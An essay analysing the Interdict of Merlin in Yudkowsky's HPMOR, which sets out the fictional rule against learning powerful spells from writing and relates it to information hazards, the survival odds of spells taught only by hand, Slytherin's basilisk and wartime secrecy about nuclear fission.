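# The Interdict of Merlin in Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality, and the control of dangerous knowledge

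## What the Interdict forbids and why Merlin imposed it

The Interdict of Merlin is a law of magic in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a 122-chapter novel that Eliezer Yudkowsky published online in instalments between February 2010 and March 2015. It prevents anyone from learning a powerful spell from a written record, so such spells can pass only from one living person to another. Yudkowsky, who writes mainly about the dangers of artificial intelligence, took his setting from J. K. Rowling's children's books but added the Interdict and changed Harry's upbringing. His Harry grows up with a kind aunt and her husband, an Oxford professor, reading science and science fiction, and arrives at Hogwarts, the school of magic, planning to find out by experiment how magic works. Discussing the Interdict reveals most of the plot's secrets.

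### The rule in Harry's words

In *Chapter 23* of HPMOR, Harry states the rule while explaining to Draco Malfoy, a classmate from an old wizarding family, why one of their experiments failed. He says the Interdict stops people from getting powerful spells out of books. He tells Draco that if you find a powerful wizard's notes, you can read them, but "they won't make sense to you", and that the knowledge "has to go from one living mind to another". Draco hits himself on the forehead and seems to have already known about the Interdict but forgotten that it mattered here.

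On this account, a wizard's notes survive and his grandchildren can inherit them, but neither they nor a thief could understand the contents. The fan-written HPMOR Wiki describes the Interdict as a bond over the entire world, with no known way of disobeying it directly. Harry does not explain whether the words look like nonsense or their meaning slips away as one reads. In a LessWrong forum discussion titled *[HPMOR related]*, one commenter remarks that the novel hardly ever shows the Interdict at work, and suggests that a scene in which a wizard casts a spell with incomprehensible words might be an example.

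The Interdict still allows a wizard who knows a terrible spell to teach it in person to anyone willing to learn. It sets no requirements for the character of the teacher or the pupil, so control of such spells depends on whom their holders choose to trust.

Wizards can apparently also still invent spells, although Harry does not say so. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion asked how wizards could ever create new spells if knowledge can only be handed down. A commenter replied, while calling it speculation, that the Interdict stops knowledge from being passed on through lifeless media but does not prevent discovery. This is the natural reading of Harry's sentence, which is about books. On this reading, a witch could work out a lost spell from first principles, but if she died without teaching it to anyone, the next person would have to work it out again.

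### The legend of Merlin's sacrifice

HPMOR gives the reason for the rule much later, in *Chapter 80*, when Harry attends a trial before the Wizengamot, magical Britain's governing assembly and court. Before the trial, the narrator describes the hall, whose dark stone walls would survive a nuclear explosion unharmed. The wars that had destroyed every other known seat of wizardry ended when it was built. According to legend, Merlin willed the walls into existence when he gathered the strongest surviving wizards and overawed them into making him their leader. Seers, who have the gift of prophecy, still foretold "the end of the world and its magic", so Merlin gave up his life, his wizardry and his time to put the Interdict in force.

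Merlin first tried a political remedy, bringing the dangerous people into one room under one leader. He turned to what those people knew, and what others could learn from them after their deaths, only when the prophecies continued.

The novel leaves unclear how much of this happened. The narrator attributes the story to tradition three times in two sentences, with "Legend holds", "the legend continues" and "the story goes". A little later, the narrator describes how Merlin's office of Chief Warlock came down to Albus Dumbledore, the headmaster of Hogwarts, through an unbroken chain of good choices, then adds that this is what Dumbledore's faction says, that Draco's father would tell it differently, and that people in Asia tell other tales altogether. This caution applies most directly to the line of Chief Warlocks, but it is a reason to doubt the rest of the story too. Harry encounters the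 Interdict himself, so it does exist in the novel, but the account of why Merlin made it is a belief held in magical Britain.

The narrator says that no power still known to wizardkind could raise such a hall again, and calls it a pity that nobody knows how to make the walls any more.

Each Chief Warlock picks the next in person, and the narrator counts picking someone good, who can in turn recognise good successors, as the most important duty of the office. Under the Interdict, powerful spells also pass in person from a holder to a chosen heir, but the Interdict does not require the holder to choose with the same care.

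Yudkowsky later explained the motive more plainly in a 2025 interview with Gretta, *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore*. He said that Merlin acted because wizards were discovering, passing on and popularising too much destructive magic, and civilization was starting to totter. This account is part of his Nested Nerfing Hypothesis, in which the novel's world results from one imperfect limit on magic after another. He presented the motive as already in the novel, but the passage in chapter 80 includes the wars and the prophecies without mentioning that destructive spells were becoming popular. The explicit link between the spread of knowledge and the danger comes from his commentary, and it makes the Interdict a policy one can argue about rather than a piece of mythology.

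### Which spells count as powerful

Harry's statement is hard to reconcile with Hogwarts, where pupils learn magic from textbooks and library books. Hermione Granger, Harry's friend and the best student in their year, learns sixteen spells by reading alone. Tom Riddle, the young wizard who became the murderous Lord Voldemort, found the original horcrux spell in a book. This is a stronger objection because the spell, which creates a magical object that preserves something of its maker beyond death, is not elementary. The LessWrong discussion began with the same difficulty, raising the questions of why books in such a world would contain spells at all, and who would believe a written ritual for making the Philosopher's Stone if nobody could learn it from the page.

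Two of the people who answered proposed that Riddle had learned the spell from a living source after all, which would make the problem disappear. Another copied in a reply that Yudkowsky himself had given on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and his reply puts the original horcrux spell in a book. According to Yudkowsky, the Interdict covers any magical secret whose disclosure could cause "wide-scale catastrophes", directly or indirectly. Hermione's sixteen spells fall below that line, and so, he indicates, does the horcrux spell, which he classes as relatively strong magic. Above it lies the art needed to raise Hogwarts or to make the Deathly Hallows, three legendary magical objects. Nobody could record that art, and so it was lost. (He allowed that Harry's own discovery about the Patronus Charm might belong above the line too.)

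Yudkowsky does not treat his own answers as canon unless the text of the novel supports them. He labelled his Stack Exchange answer "Opinion of God", a play on "Word of God", the fan-fiction term for an author's ruling. In the 2025 interview, he likewise said that his ideas about the story do not become real until the story proves them. The HPMOR Wiki nevertheless cites the Stack Exchange answer as Word of God in a footnote, though its main text qualifies the catastrophe rule with "it is thought".

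Even as opinion, the answer does not fully explain the examples. A spell that makes a mass murderer very hard to kill could surely lead to a catastrophe indirectly, and in Riddle's case it nearly does, but raising a castle is not a catastrophe. The examples make better sense if what matters is everything a wizard could do with the underlying art. Someone able to conjure walls that withstand a nuclear blast can presumably conjure other things. In the 2025 interview, Yudkowsky described the effect of the Interdict as the loss of magic "over a certain power threshold", which is closer to Harry's original "powerful" and does not mention consequences. Tests based on power and on consequences will often pick out the same spells, but they give different results for a modest spell that happens to be ruinous in the wrong hands. The novel offers no way to tell which test Merlin's magic applies.

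A commenter in the LessWrong discussion proposed a different solution, in which "high-level" is relative to the learner. A wizard who already understands most of an art can follow notes that would baffle a beginner, and an author might in principle leave a series of hints, each preparing the reader for the next. The commenter supposed that many wizards try this and usually fail, but that Riddle had worked out enough on his own to fill the gaps.

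This reading explains both Hermione and Riddle with one idea, and it fits Harry's phrase about notes that make no sense *to you*. But if unreadability depends only on how much the reader already knows, the Interdict begins to look like the ordinary difficulty a novice has with an advanced textbook. The reading also makes it hard to explain why the art used to raise Hogwarts was completely lost, since some gifted wizard should have recovered it from notes over the centuries. And the Interdict would be a poor safeguard, because it would stop dabblers but not someone as talented and prepared as Tom Riddle.

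Yudkowsky's version is the better guide to what he intended, and it gives the Interdict a purpose that matches the legend. The novel itself establishes only that some magic can be written down and some cannot, with the boundary somewhere above the horcrux spell and below the raising of Hogwarts.

### Dangerous to know, or dangerous for others to know

Outside fiction, the usual name for such secrets is "information hazards", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines one as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False beliefs also do plenty of damage, but the remedy for them is more truth, so Bostrom limited the definition to cases where true information causes the harm.

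He sorted the hazards partly by the form in which the information is conveyed. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. The idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be enough for a capable physicist, who can work out the rest. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to facts that may already be public. If a country's experts constantly discuss defending against viral attack, an adversary choosing among many weapons learns which one they fear.

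The Interdict thoroughly controls data hazards, such as a wizard's notes on a powerful spell, but does much less about ideas. Bostrom observed that demonstrating that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. The Wizengamot's meeting place is such a demonstration, since any witch who looks at its walls knows that someone once had the power to make them. Bostrom also warned that clumsy suppression tends to backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment infers that the secret is valuable. The Interdict may inherently have this flaw. If a dead wizard's notes are clear on every page but one, a thoughtful reader can infer that the unclear page is important.

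Bostrom's category covers both harm to other people and harm to the person who learns the information. For the second kind, he listed the "spoiler hazard" of finding out how a film ends and the "knowing-too-much hazard" of becoming a target because of what one knows. Yudkowsky thinks this breadth is a mistake. In *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info* (July 2022), he asked people to keep the short form "infohazard" for information that the hearer personally would rather not hear.

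Yudkowsky's main example was a cheap way of making nuclear weapons from household materials. Learning it would not hurt the average person, and might even benefit them, since they could use it for conquest or sell it to somebody who would. Society would still much rather that nobody knew it than that everybody did. He said the same of the DNA sequence of smallpox, which he would not expect to harm his own thinking if he read it. A spoiler, by contrast, harms the person who hears it. You might pay a penny not to hear it, and people who hide it behind a warning are doing you a favour. Yudkowsky worried that "infohazard" had acquired a mystical air from its use for information that hurts the hearer, and that using the same word for weapons secrets would make keeping them seem mystical too, when it is a much more mundane business. For information that is dangerous to society, he first preferred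 "sociohazard" and then settled on "exfohazard".

One commenter objected to the change, pointing out that people in biodefence do use "infohazard" in Bostrom's wider sense. The commenter added that the narrow sense seemed quite uncommon, and that Bostrom and those who work with his term should be allowed to keep it. The commenter had once proposed "cognitohazard" for information that harms the knower, and admitted that it had not caught on either. "Exfohazard" has found some users. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Can knowledge hurt you* treats it as another name for what Sandberg calls external information hazards, which let someone harm others through malice or incompetence.

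The Interdict addresses the same kind of danger as the household bomb. A wizard who learns a powerful spell is better off, at least until his neighbours learn it too, and Merlin meant to protect everyone else. Bostrom's term for such knowledge is "information hazard", and Yudkowsky's is "exfohazard". Applying these terms to the Interdict is an interpretation. Yudkowsky did not mention the Interdict in the 2022 post, and he has not presented it as a parable about either kind of hazard.

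The difference between the two senses helps explain why Merlin would have needed a law of magic rather than a warning. A label is enough for a spoiler because the writer and the reader have the same interests. On a spell that can destroy a city, the same label would attract the readers who most want to destroy one.

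## Lost spells and Slytherin's basilisk

### Why wizards grew weaker

The experiment that failed in chapter 23 was one of four. Harry and Draco both accept that wizards are less powerful than they were when Hogwarts was founded about eight centuries earlier, but they disagree about why. Draco's family blames marriages with Muggles, with Muggleborns (witches and wizards whose parents are Muggles) and with Squibs (the non-magical children of wizards). Harry doubts this because Hermione is a talented witch and a Muggleborn.

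Harry and Draco's list in HPMOR has six hypotheses for why wizards are less powerful than they used to be. The three most important are that magic itself may be fading out of the world, wizards may be diluting their blood, or knowledge of powerful spells may be disappearing. The others are that wizards eat the wrong foods as children, that Muggle technology interferes with magic, and that the strongest wizards have fewer children. If blood is the cause, Draco's family is right about whom wizards should marry. If magic is fading, nobody knows how to stop it. If the cause is lost knowledge, today's wizards are at least still as capable as their ancestors.

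Test A looked for spells that wizards still know but can no longer cast. Fading magic or thinning blood should leave such spells behind, while lost knowledge should not, because the spells themselves would be forgotten. Harry found none, but after learning about the Interdict he realised that he would probably have found none whichever explanation was true. Old books could not have preserved a powerful spell in usable form, and hardly anyone would teach a pupil, by word of mouth, a spell that had stopped working. He therefore recorded the result as inconclusive.

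That may be slightly too harsh. If magic had been fading steadily for 800 years, some spells should have failed within living memory, and an old witch would remember a spell that used to work for her. Harry returns to the failed test at the end and remarks that, Interdict or not, he found no known spell that nobody could cast. This is weak evidence for lost knowledge, and its strength depends on how hard he looked, which the chapter does not describe.

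For test B, Draco asked the oldest talking portraits in Hogwarts which spells first-year pupils cast in their day. English had changed so much that other portraits had to translate. He recognised about half of the spells, and the rest sounded no stronger than modern ones. Harry counts this as weak evidence for fading magic rather than mixed blood, which is odd because a general decline in either magic or wizards ought to show in beginners' spells too. The portraits describe a world in which the easy spells have stayed the same and only the hard ones have vanished. The Interdict would produce that pattern, since it leaves elementary magic in the textbooks.

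### Six wizards among twenty-eight children

Test C is the most careful of the four. Harry explains heredity to Draco with two rows of paper scraps. A child's genetic recipe has two copies of everything, one picked at random from each parent's pair. Blood could thin out if many places in the recipe each add a little magic, as many do for height. Two Squibs would then mostly have Squib children and "once in a while" a wizard, probably a feeble one.

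In the other version, a single genetic location determines whether someone is magical. Two magic copies make a wizard, one makes a Squib and none makes a Muggle. A quarter of two Squibs' children should then be wizards, half Squibs and a quarter Muggles, the pattern Gregor Mendel found in inheritance. In this version, a wizard with a Squib parent is as magical as any other, and differences in power come from study and practice.

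Harry insists on stating the prediction before he looks at Draco's records. He expects ten wizards among forty children, but says that seven or thirteen would still be a strong sign of the single gene. Draco has records of twenty-eight children of Squib couples. A quarter of them, or seven, should be wizards, and six were.

Six is close to seven, and chance would often move the count by two or so in either direction. It is less certain that the result rules out the blood theory, because "once in a while" doesn't specify a rate. If one in twenty children of Squib couples were wizards, six or more among twenty-eight would turn up in about one sample in 400. At one in ten, it would happen in about one sample in eighteen. Draco also found the families by asking portraits whether they knew anyone who would admit to having been friends with Squibs, and people may remember a Squib couple better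 if one of the children turned out to be a wizard. Harry also doesn't check whether half the children were Squibs, or whether the six wizards were weak ones. It is a good test for classroom detective work, but Harry is too confident in it when he says "that's that, then" and moves on.

Harry then asks what magic affects besides wizards, and Draco answers without thinking: magical creatures. This becomes test D. A chain of portraits from the twelfth, fourteenth and seventeenth centuries translates the questions. Dragons, trolls, phoenixes and house elves were no stronger then than now. Harry worries that the creatures most dependent on magic might have died out, so he asks for the most powerful ones the old portraits knew. The only unfamiliar name is the mind flayer, which wizards had exterminated. It sounds less frightening than creatures that still exist.

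Harry then uses the test results to narrow down the explanations. Test C rules out mixed blood and the idea that strong wizards are having too few children, since strength is not inherited by degrees. Test D rules out fading magic and is evidence against interference from technology. Test B is evidence against bad food. This leaves lost knowledge as the remaining explanation.

The Interdict therefore ruins the one test in this episode that looked directly for lost knowledge, and it is also the best explanation of how the knowledge was lost. In the scene, Harry concludes that knowledge is disappearing but leaves the cause open, though if powerful spells are lost when their last holder dies, little other explanation is needed. Yudkowsky himself linked the loss to the Interdict in the interview with Gretta.

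### The odds of a spell surviving

The novel gives no rate at which spells disappear, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a spell passes from one teacher to one pupil every 25 years. In 800 years it must be passed on 32 times. If each handover succeeds with probability *p*, the spell survives with probability *p*³². With *k* separate lines of teaching, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − (1 − *p*³²)ᵏ.

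| Separate lines of teaching | Success at each handover | Chance that the spell survives 800 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | about 3% |
| 10 | 90% | about 29% |
| 1 | 99% | about 72% |
| 2 | 99% | about 92% |

If each teacher has a nine-in-ten chance of finding a willing pupil and finishing the lessons before dying in a duel, the spell has only about a 3% chance of surviving thirty-two generations. Ten such lines together are less likely to preserve it than one line of very careful teachers, and it would take 66 to come within a couple of percentage points of the two careful lines in the last row.

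If a spell can be learned from a book, a witch can die without a pupil and someone can still learn it from her notes a century later. Under the Interdict, a single failure to pass the spell on ends that line of teaching, and the spell can then be recovered only from another line or by rediscovery.

Wizards do make discoveries. Yudkowsky told Gretta that the words of the levitation charm, "Wingardium Leviosa", sound several hundred years old at most, which is why Harry has to abandon his theory that the Atlanteans built them into magic. If the words are that recent, somebody must have invented the charm, or at least attached those words to it, long after Atlantis. But levitation is a beginner's charm, so its invention is little evidence of how often wizards rediscover the kind of magic that built Hogwarts.

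The formula does not take into account what a spell is for. A cure known to one solitary healer will probably be lost, while a curse that a disciplined family teaches to every eldest child may last indefinitely. Good people may share more and so preserve more, but a family that wants to keep an advantage over its neighbours also has a strong reason to teach the next generation.

A more awkward problem for Merlin's policy is that teaching alone can't easily keep a powerful spell both rare and safe from being forgotten. If each holder tries to teach two pupils instead of one, again with a 90% chance of success for each, the chance that the spell lasts 800 years rises from about 3% to almost 99%. But the number of people who know it also grows by 80% in each generation, so after ten generations, or 250 years, more than 350 people can cast it on average. The Interdict therefore does little to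 restrict a spell whose holders teach it freely. It mainly restricts spells whose holders are secretive, by causing those spells to be lost.

### A teacher that lives for centuries

In Rowling's books, Salazar Slytherin, one of the four founders of Hogwarts, leaves a gigantic serpent called a basilisk in a hidden chamber under the school so that his heir can use it to purge Hogwarts of Muggleborns. In HPMOR, Slytherin instead taught the basilisk his secrets so that it could repeat them to his heirs centuries later. A message he left in the Sorting Hat, which assigns new pupils to their houses, tells anyone who seeks his secrets to speak to his snake.

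Professor Quirrell, who teaches Defence Against the Dark Arts, explains the basilisk's purpose to Harry in Chapter 49. The basilisk satisfies the letter of the Interdict, since knowledge still passes from one living mind to another, but it avoids the long chain of teachers. Slytherin's lore needs only two successful lessons, from him to the snake and from the snake to the heir. At the invented 90% success rate per lesson, the lore's chance of reaching an heir after 800 years is 81% instead of 3%, provided that the snake lives and remembers. The snake can also teach more than one heir, so it preserves secrets nearly as well as a book.

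The basilisk is also better guarded than a book, because only people who can speak to snakes can consult it, and that ability runs in Slytherin's line. But people can inherit the ability without having good character. The Chief Warlocks who followed Merlin were each supposed to choose a good successor in person, whereas Slytherin chose his successors by blood, centuries before they were born, so he could not judge them.

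One of them was Tom Riddle. According to Quirrell, Voldemort learned what the basilisk had to teach and then killed it so that nobody else could learn it. The novel later reveals that Quirrell is Voldemort, which makes him a compromised source. He knows better than anyone what happened in the chamber, but he has a strong reason to discourage Harry from going there to look.

His story leaves unclear why no earlier heir had killed the basilisk, which was apparently still alive in the 1940s. Perhaps none of them was strong enough, or perhaps they wanted their own children to learn from it too. Voldemort intends to live forever, so he gains nothing by leaving it alive to teach an heir, and he has much to fear from a rival it might teach.

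The Interdict made this monopoly easy to secure. If Slytherin had been able to write his secrets down, Voldemort would have needed to hunt for every copy and could never have been sure he had found the last. Because of the Interdict, he only had to kill the basilisk. Merlin's rule was supposed to limit dangerous power, but it left the most ruthless wizard of his age as the only person with Slytherin's lore, and his opponents could learn it only from him.

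Someone defending Merlin could reply that one Voldemort is better than fifty, and that a library open to all would have armed every Dark Wizard in Europe. If the worry is that somebody will destroy the world, it is better for fewer people to have the means. But this assumes that the people who lose access are as dangerous as the one who keeps it. Here they were less dangerous, and that was not just bad luck, because Voldemort gained his monopoly by killing the teacher, which a scrupulous heir would have been less likely to do.

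The Interdict does restrain him elsewhere. In Chapter 102, Quirrell describes the original horcrux spell to Harry. It stores the caster's memories in a device, which later imprints them on whoever picks it up. He explains that powerful spells do not survive the transfer because Merlin's Interdict stops them from passing through something that is not truly alive. Dark Wizards who came back this way were weaker than before and easy to defeat. He says this in Parseltongue, the snake language. The novel later establishes that nobody can lie in Parseltongue, so this explanation is better evidence than his account of the basilisk.

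The horcrux passage also makes Harry's original wording more precise. The carrier must be alive, but its intelligence and intentions don't matter. A snake can transmit spells covered by the Interdict, but a device that holds a wizard's memories cannot, even though it is far closer to a mind than a page of notes is.

Readers who dislike the novel have admired the basilisk too. The pseudonymous blogger su3su2u1, in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, gave the book 1.5 stars out of 5 and dismissed it as a largely forgettable power fantasy, but put the Interdict and the basilisk first among its "legitimately clever reworkings" of Rowling. The praise is for the plotting, and it is deserved: a monster that had been a weapon with a grudge now has a reason to exist, and the reason follows from a rule that the reader already knows. (The review states that rule a little loosely,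 as a ban on writing powerful spells down rather than on learning them from writing.)

The same review makes a more serious complaint. su3su2u1 observed that HPMOR argues that scientists should hide dangerous discoveries, yet portrays secrecy as the reason wizards have stopped making progress, and perhaps as the reason they have not already ended death. The reviewer took this for a conflict between the theme and the setting. It need not be one, because a restriction can be worth having even when it causes great losses, and chapter 23 presents them fairly candidly. The complaint still has some merit, because the novel never lets anyone compare the losses with the benefits. Readers can see what wizards have forgotten, but they can't count the catastrophes that Merlin prevented, if he prevented any, because those never happened.

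### The Nested Nerfing Hypothesis

In the 2025 interview, Yudkowsky placed the Interdict and the basilisk within the much longer history described by his Nested Nerfing Hypothesis. ("Nerfing" is gamers' slang for weakening something too powerful.) In that history, each limit on magic holds only until later generations find gaps in it and the danger returns.

The history starts from an argument by an old magical philosopher whom Yudkowsky invented but never had room for in the novel. Most of the universe looks non-magical, the philosopher notes, but a magical universe could contain a spell that makes things look ordinary, whereas an ordinary universe has no way to produce magic. Therefore the universe must be magical underneath. It is a neat argument and not a strong one, since it takes for granted that magic cannot arise from anything simpler. Yudkowsky told Gretta how the rest might follow:

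1. At first there is magic everywhere, and any small piece of it might blow up the rest. Some magical being imposes the laws of physics as a spell to hold things together, or perhaps the spell arises by itself.
2. The spell has a flaw. Conscious beings end up with magic of their own.
3. Somebody adds an artificial set of genes to human beings, the "Muggle chromosome", which makes a person's brain use its magic to cancel its magic. Mutations sometimes damage these genes, and wizards reappear among the Muggles.
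4. The wizards of Atlantis build a powerful civilization and then erase themselves from time. Most of those left are Muggles, but the mutations continue, and by the Middle Ages there are strong wizards again.
5. Merlin imposes the Interdict, and the most powerful magic begins to die out.
6. Wizards find small loopholes in the Interdict. Yudkowsky's example is Slytherin's serpent.

The third step rejects Harry's interpretation of test C but not his data. Harry thought wizards carry a gene for magic. In Yudkowsky's account, they carry broken copies of a gene complex that blocks magic. Because the complex sits on one chromosome, two Squibs will still have a wizard about a quarter of the time, so Harry's count of six children out of twenty-eight is consistent with both theories.

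The revision also partly supports Draco's side. Yudkowsky explained that wizards with recent Muggleborn ancestors would be more likely to have Squib children, because their copies of the complex may be only slightly damaged, and the ordinary shuffling of genes between chromosomes can sometimes repair the damage. Draco would have pointed out this pattern, and Harry would at first have dismissed it. So blood purists may have noticed something real about Squibs and built a false theory of declining power on it.

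The fourth step fits the pattern less well than the others, because the Atlanteans limited magic as a side effect of wiping themselves out, not for the good of those who came after. Yudkowsky allowed for this when he described the cycle as a series of patches with holes, interrupted by events that fail to destroy magic completely.

If the history is right, the Interdict was never going to be permanent, so it is fairest to judge it by how long it delayed disaster. Merlin's prophets foresaw the end of the world, which still hasn't happened many centuries later. In that time, the Interdict caused most of the strongest magic to be lost, and its best-known loophole let Voldemort acquire a large share of what remained.

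Yudkowsky told Gretta that the only ultimate truth about this magic is that J. K. Rowling made it up for a children's book. He called his own hypothesis a rationalization, in the usual sense of inventing reasons afterwards. He compared explaining something to compressing a computer file, because a good explanation is shorter than the thing it explains. That is possible only if the thing came from a few simple rules. Rowling's magic did not, and nobody can add the rules later. The hypothesis fits the world of HPMOR because Yudkowsky shaped it to fit, so the fit is not evidence that dangerous knowledge moves in cycles of this kind in the real world.

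## Secrets kept by choice: nuclear weapons, the Patronus Charm and Harry's discoveries

### Quirrell's complaint about the physicists

The Interdict binds everybody, whether or not they agree with it. Wizards in HPMOR also keep secrets that no law of magic protects, and Professor Quirrell thinks Muggle scientists should have done the same. He argues this in Chapter 20, after Harry tells him he plans to become a scientist as the first step toward understanding the universe and then rewriting it. Quirrell loses his temper and says Muggles will kill everyone some day. When Harry asks whether he means nuclear weapons, Quirrell almost shouts his answer.

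He argues that wizards who can't resist meddling die early, from lesser dangers. Those who live long enough to become powerful have learned to keep certain secrets from anyone without "the intelligence and the discipline" to work them out unaided. Even the most terrible Dark Wizards follow this rule. In his view, the physicists who discovered how to make nuclear weapons broke it by telling their politicians, and everyone has lived under the threat of annihilation since.

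Harry doesn't dispute any of this. It had never occurred to him that nuclear physicists might have formed a conspiracy of silence, and he tells Quirrell that he will have to think about it. He also thinks, but doesn't say, that physicists may be hiding all sorts of destructive secrets, of which only nuclear weapons escaped, and that the world would look the same to him either way. He is right that outsiders can count only the secrets that leak, so secrecy may succeed more often than it appears to, but this isn't evidence that physicists have kept any other such secrets.

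A note at the front of the novel warns that advice from its darker characters may be "dangerously double-edged", and Quirrell is Voldemort. When he says that even Voldemort never used nuclear weapons, perhaps because he didn't want to rule over a heap of ash, he is talking about himself. A man who intends to live forever can sincerely want the planet to survive, so his motive does not make the argument wrong. His rule is still a bad one, because it tests people for ability and self-control. He has plenty of both, so it would have allowed the young Tom Riddle to learn any secret.

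The part about lesser perils doesn't apply to physics either. Careless wizards may blow themselves up with minor spells before they learn the powerful ones. Nothing comparable eliminated reckless physicists in the 1930s, because they could do the decisive experiments safely on a laboratory bench.

### What Szilard hid and what Flyorov noticed

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, tried to organise something close to the conspiracy that Harry imagines. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had already published their evidence that uranium nuclei can split, in January 1939. Physicists still didn't know whether each split releases enough neutrons to split further nuclei, which would make a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb, possible. In February Szilard asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to hold back any results on the question. Joliot-Curie's team published anyway,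 in March and again in April, when they estimated about three and a half neutrons per split. Within days of the April paper, two physicists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about a new kind of explosive.

Szilard had more success in 1940 with Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same problem at Columbia University. The kind of reactor they wanted needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many, and Fermi's measurements showed that pure graphite would work. Szilard asked him not to publish. By Szilard's later account, Fermi lost his temper and thought the request absurd, but gave way after George Pegram, a senior colleague, took Szilard's side. In Germany, Walther Bothe also measured graphite but got a discouraging result, probably because his sample contained impurities. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which came slowly from a single plant in Norway.

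Szilard's secret probably made graphite, a cheaper route to a reactor, look worse to the Germans than it was, but it was not the only reason they didn't use it. Bothe's colleagues would certainly have realised that something was wrong with their measurement if they had seen Fermi's. However, another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, recognised the problem of impurities during the war, and army officials decided that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much.

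American physicists later held back papers on fission in general, which was easier to notice. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to the 1940 report in which he and Konstantin Petrzhak showed that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

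Nobody notices one missing measurement in a busy field, but anyone who used to read the field's papers can guess why they have all stopped, as Bostrom's warning about clumsy suppression would predict. Flyorov could infer from the silence only that a project existed and that able people took it seriously, not how to build a bomb. Soviet spies had also reported on British bomb research in 1941, so his letter was one of several prompts for the small programme that Stalin's government started later in 1942.

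Quirrell leaves out why the physicists told their politicians. Szilard himself helped write the August 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about uranium. He feared that German scientists would get a bomb first, and voluntary silence had just failed in Paris. Quirrell's conspiracy would have needed every capable physicist in every country to join, including those who worked for Hitler. If one group had dropped out, it might have been the only one with the bomb, much as only Voldemort had Slytherin's lore. This doesn't justify everything the physicists did later, but keeping quiet was less safe than Quirrell makes it sound.

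### A truth that disarms the person who learns it

Dementors are creatures that drain the happiness from anyone near them, and magical Britain uses them to guard its prison, Azkaban. The usual defence is the Patronus Charm, in which the caster thinks of something happy and produces a shining silver animal that keeps the Dementor away. Harry and Hermione both fail to learn it. In chapter 45 Harry works out why they failed, and destroys a Dementor with a version of the charm that nobody present has seen before.

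According to the HPMOR Wiki, Harry deduces that Dementors are death, and humanity's fear of it, in physical form. Casters of the ordinary charm use a happy thought to shield themselves from that fear without realising they are doing so. The charm therefore works only if the caster doesn't know what the happy thought is for. In *Chapter 46*, Harry reflects that you can't forget something if you know you are trying to forget it. A wizard who understands how the animal Patronus works can never cast it again.

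Harry casts his own version of the Patronus Charm by thinking of his "absolute rejection of death as the natural order". Someone who can share that thought gains much more than she loses, because she can then destroy Dementors instead of just holding them off. Harry believes that most wizards haven't had the upbringing to think this way. If he told them, they would lose the ordinary charm and still be unable to cast his.

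This secret weakens the person who learns it, whereas a destructive spell strengthens the learner and endangers other people. The secret is therefore closer to Yudkowsky's narrower sense of "infohazard", information that the hearer would rather not have. Unlike a film spoiler, it is hard to label with a useful warning, because a wizard deciding whether to listen would need to know what the secret might do to him and why, and that explanation is most of the secret. Quirrell understands the difficulty at once and stops Harry when he begins a sentence with "If I told you". He advises Harry to tell people only that they are not to know, without giving the reason, and to devise any hint carefully and at leisure.

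By then Harry has already carelessly told Quirrell and Dumbledore the thought he used, as a joke timed to make them choke on their enchanted drinks. Neither understood it. When Dumbledore asked him to explain, Harry opened his mouth to answer before he realised what he was about to do. Dumbledore can probably still cast his Patronus partly because of luck.

Harry then keeps the secret from both Dumbledore and Quirrell, for different reasons. Dumbledore could lose the ability to cast the ordinary charm if he learned it, so Harry tells him to work some things out on his own. Dumbledore asks whether Harry is only pretending to be wise, and Harry has no way to prove that he isn't. Quirrell can't cast the ordinary charm, so he doesn't face that risk, and on the walk back he asks whether Dumbledore was the only one Harry didn't trust with the secret. Harry still refuses to tell him, because he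 can't untell a secret and wants time to think. Harry doesn't yet know that Quirrell is Voldemort, but his caution keeps the secret from him.

Hermione gets a paper sealed with wax and marked only with the number 42. Harry tells her that it contains the secret, in case she ever has to fight Dementors. He has written it cryptically, so that a thief who didn't know it was about Dementors and the Patronus Charm wouldn't understand it. Hermione is afraid of Dementors and badly wants to read it, but she puts it back in her pouch.

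The arrangement relies on Hermione's self-control and on the Interdict not applying. Harry doesn't seem to consider that it might apply, although he has known about it since chapter 23. Yudkowsky later allowed that this discovery might be too powerful to be passed on in writing. If so, Hermione might have opened the paper in front of a Dementor and found that it made no sense.

Harry supposes that Godric Gryffindor, another founder of Hogwarts, knew the secret and told nobody, and that any number of other wizards may have done the same. If he is right, their silence protected everyone who relied on the ordinary charm, but it also left the Dementors in existence for centuries, when a few carefully chosen pupils might have destroyed them.

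### The law of potions that nobody writes down

Potion-makers keep a secret much as Quirrell recommends. In *Chapter 78*, Harry needs a weapon for a mock battle in which his sixteen soldiers face two armies of twenty-eight. He notices that every recipe in his textbook includes something from a magical plant or animal, and that brewing a strong potion barely tires first-year pupils. He guesses that the magic is already in the ingredients and that brewers only rearrange it. He then pays an older boy a Sickle, a silver coin, to borrow an advanced textbook for five minutes. One of its recipes, for breathing fire, uses the eggs of a creature born from magical flames, and comes with a warning that the breath can be no hotter than those flames were.

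Harry has rediscovered an ancient law that a potion gives back whatever went into making its ingredients. Wizards have deliberately left this law without a name or a standard wording, because having either might tempt somebody to write it down. A reader who wasn't wise enough to work out the law might then start inventing potions and end up like a girl at a French school of magic, who botched a potion with cat hair and is now permanently part cat.

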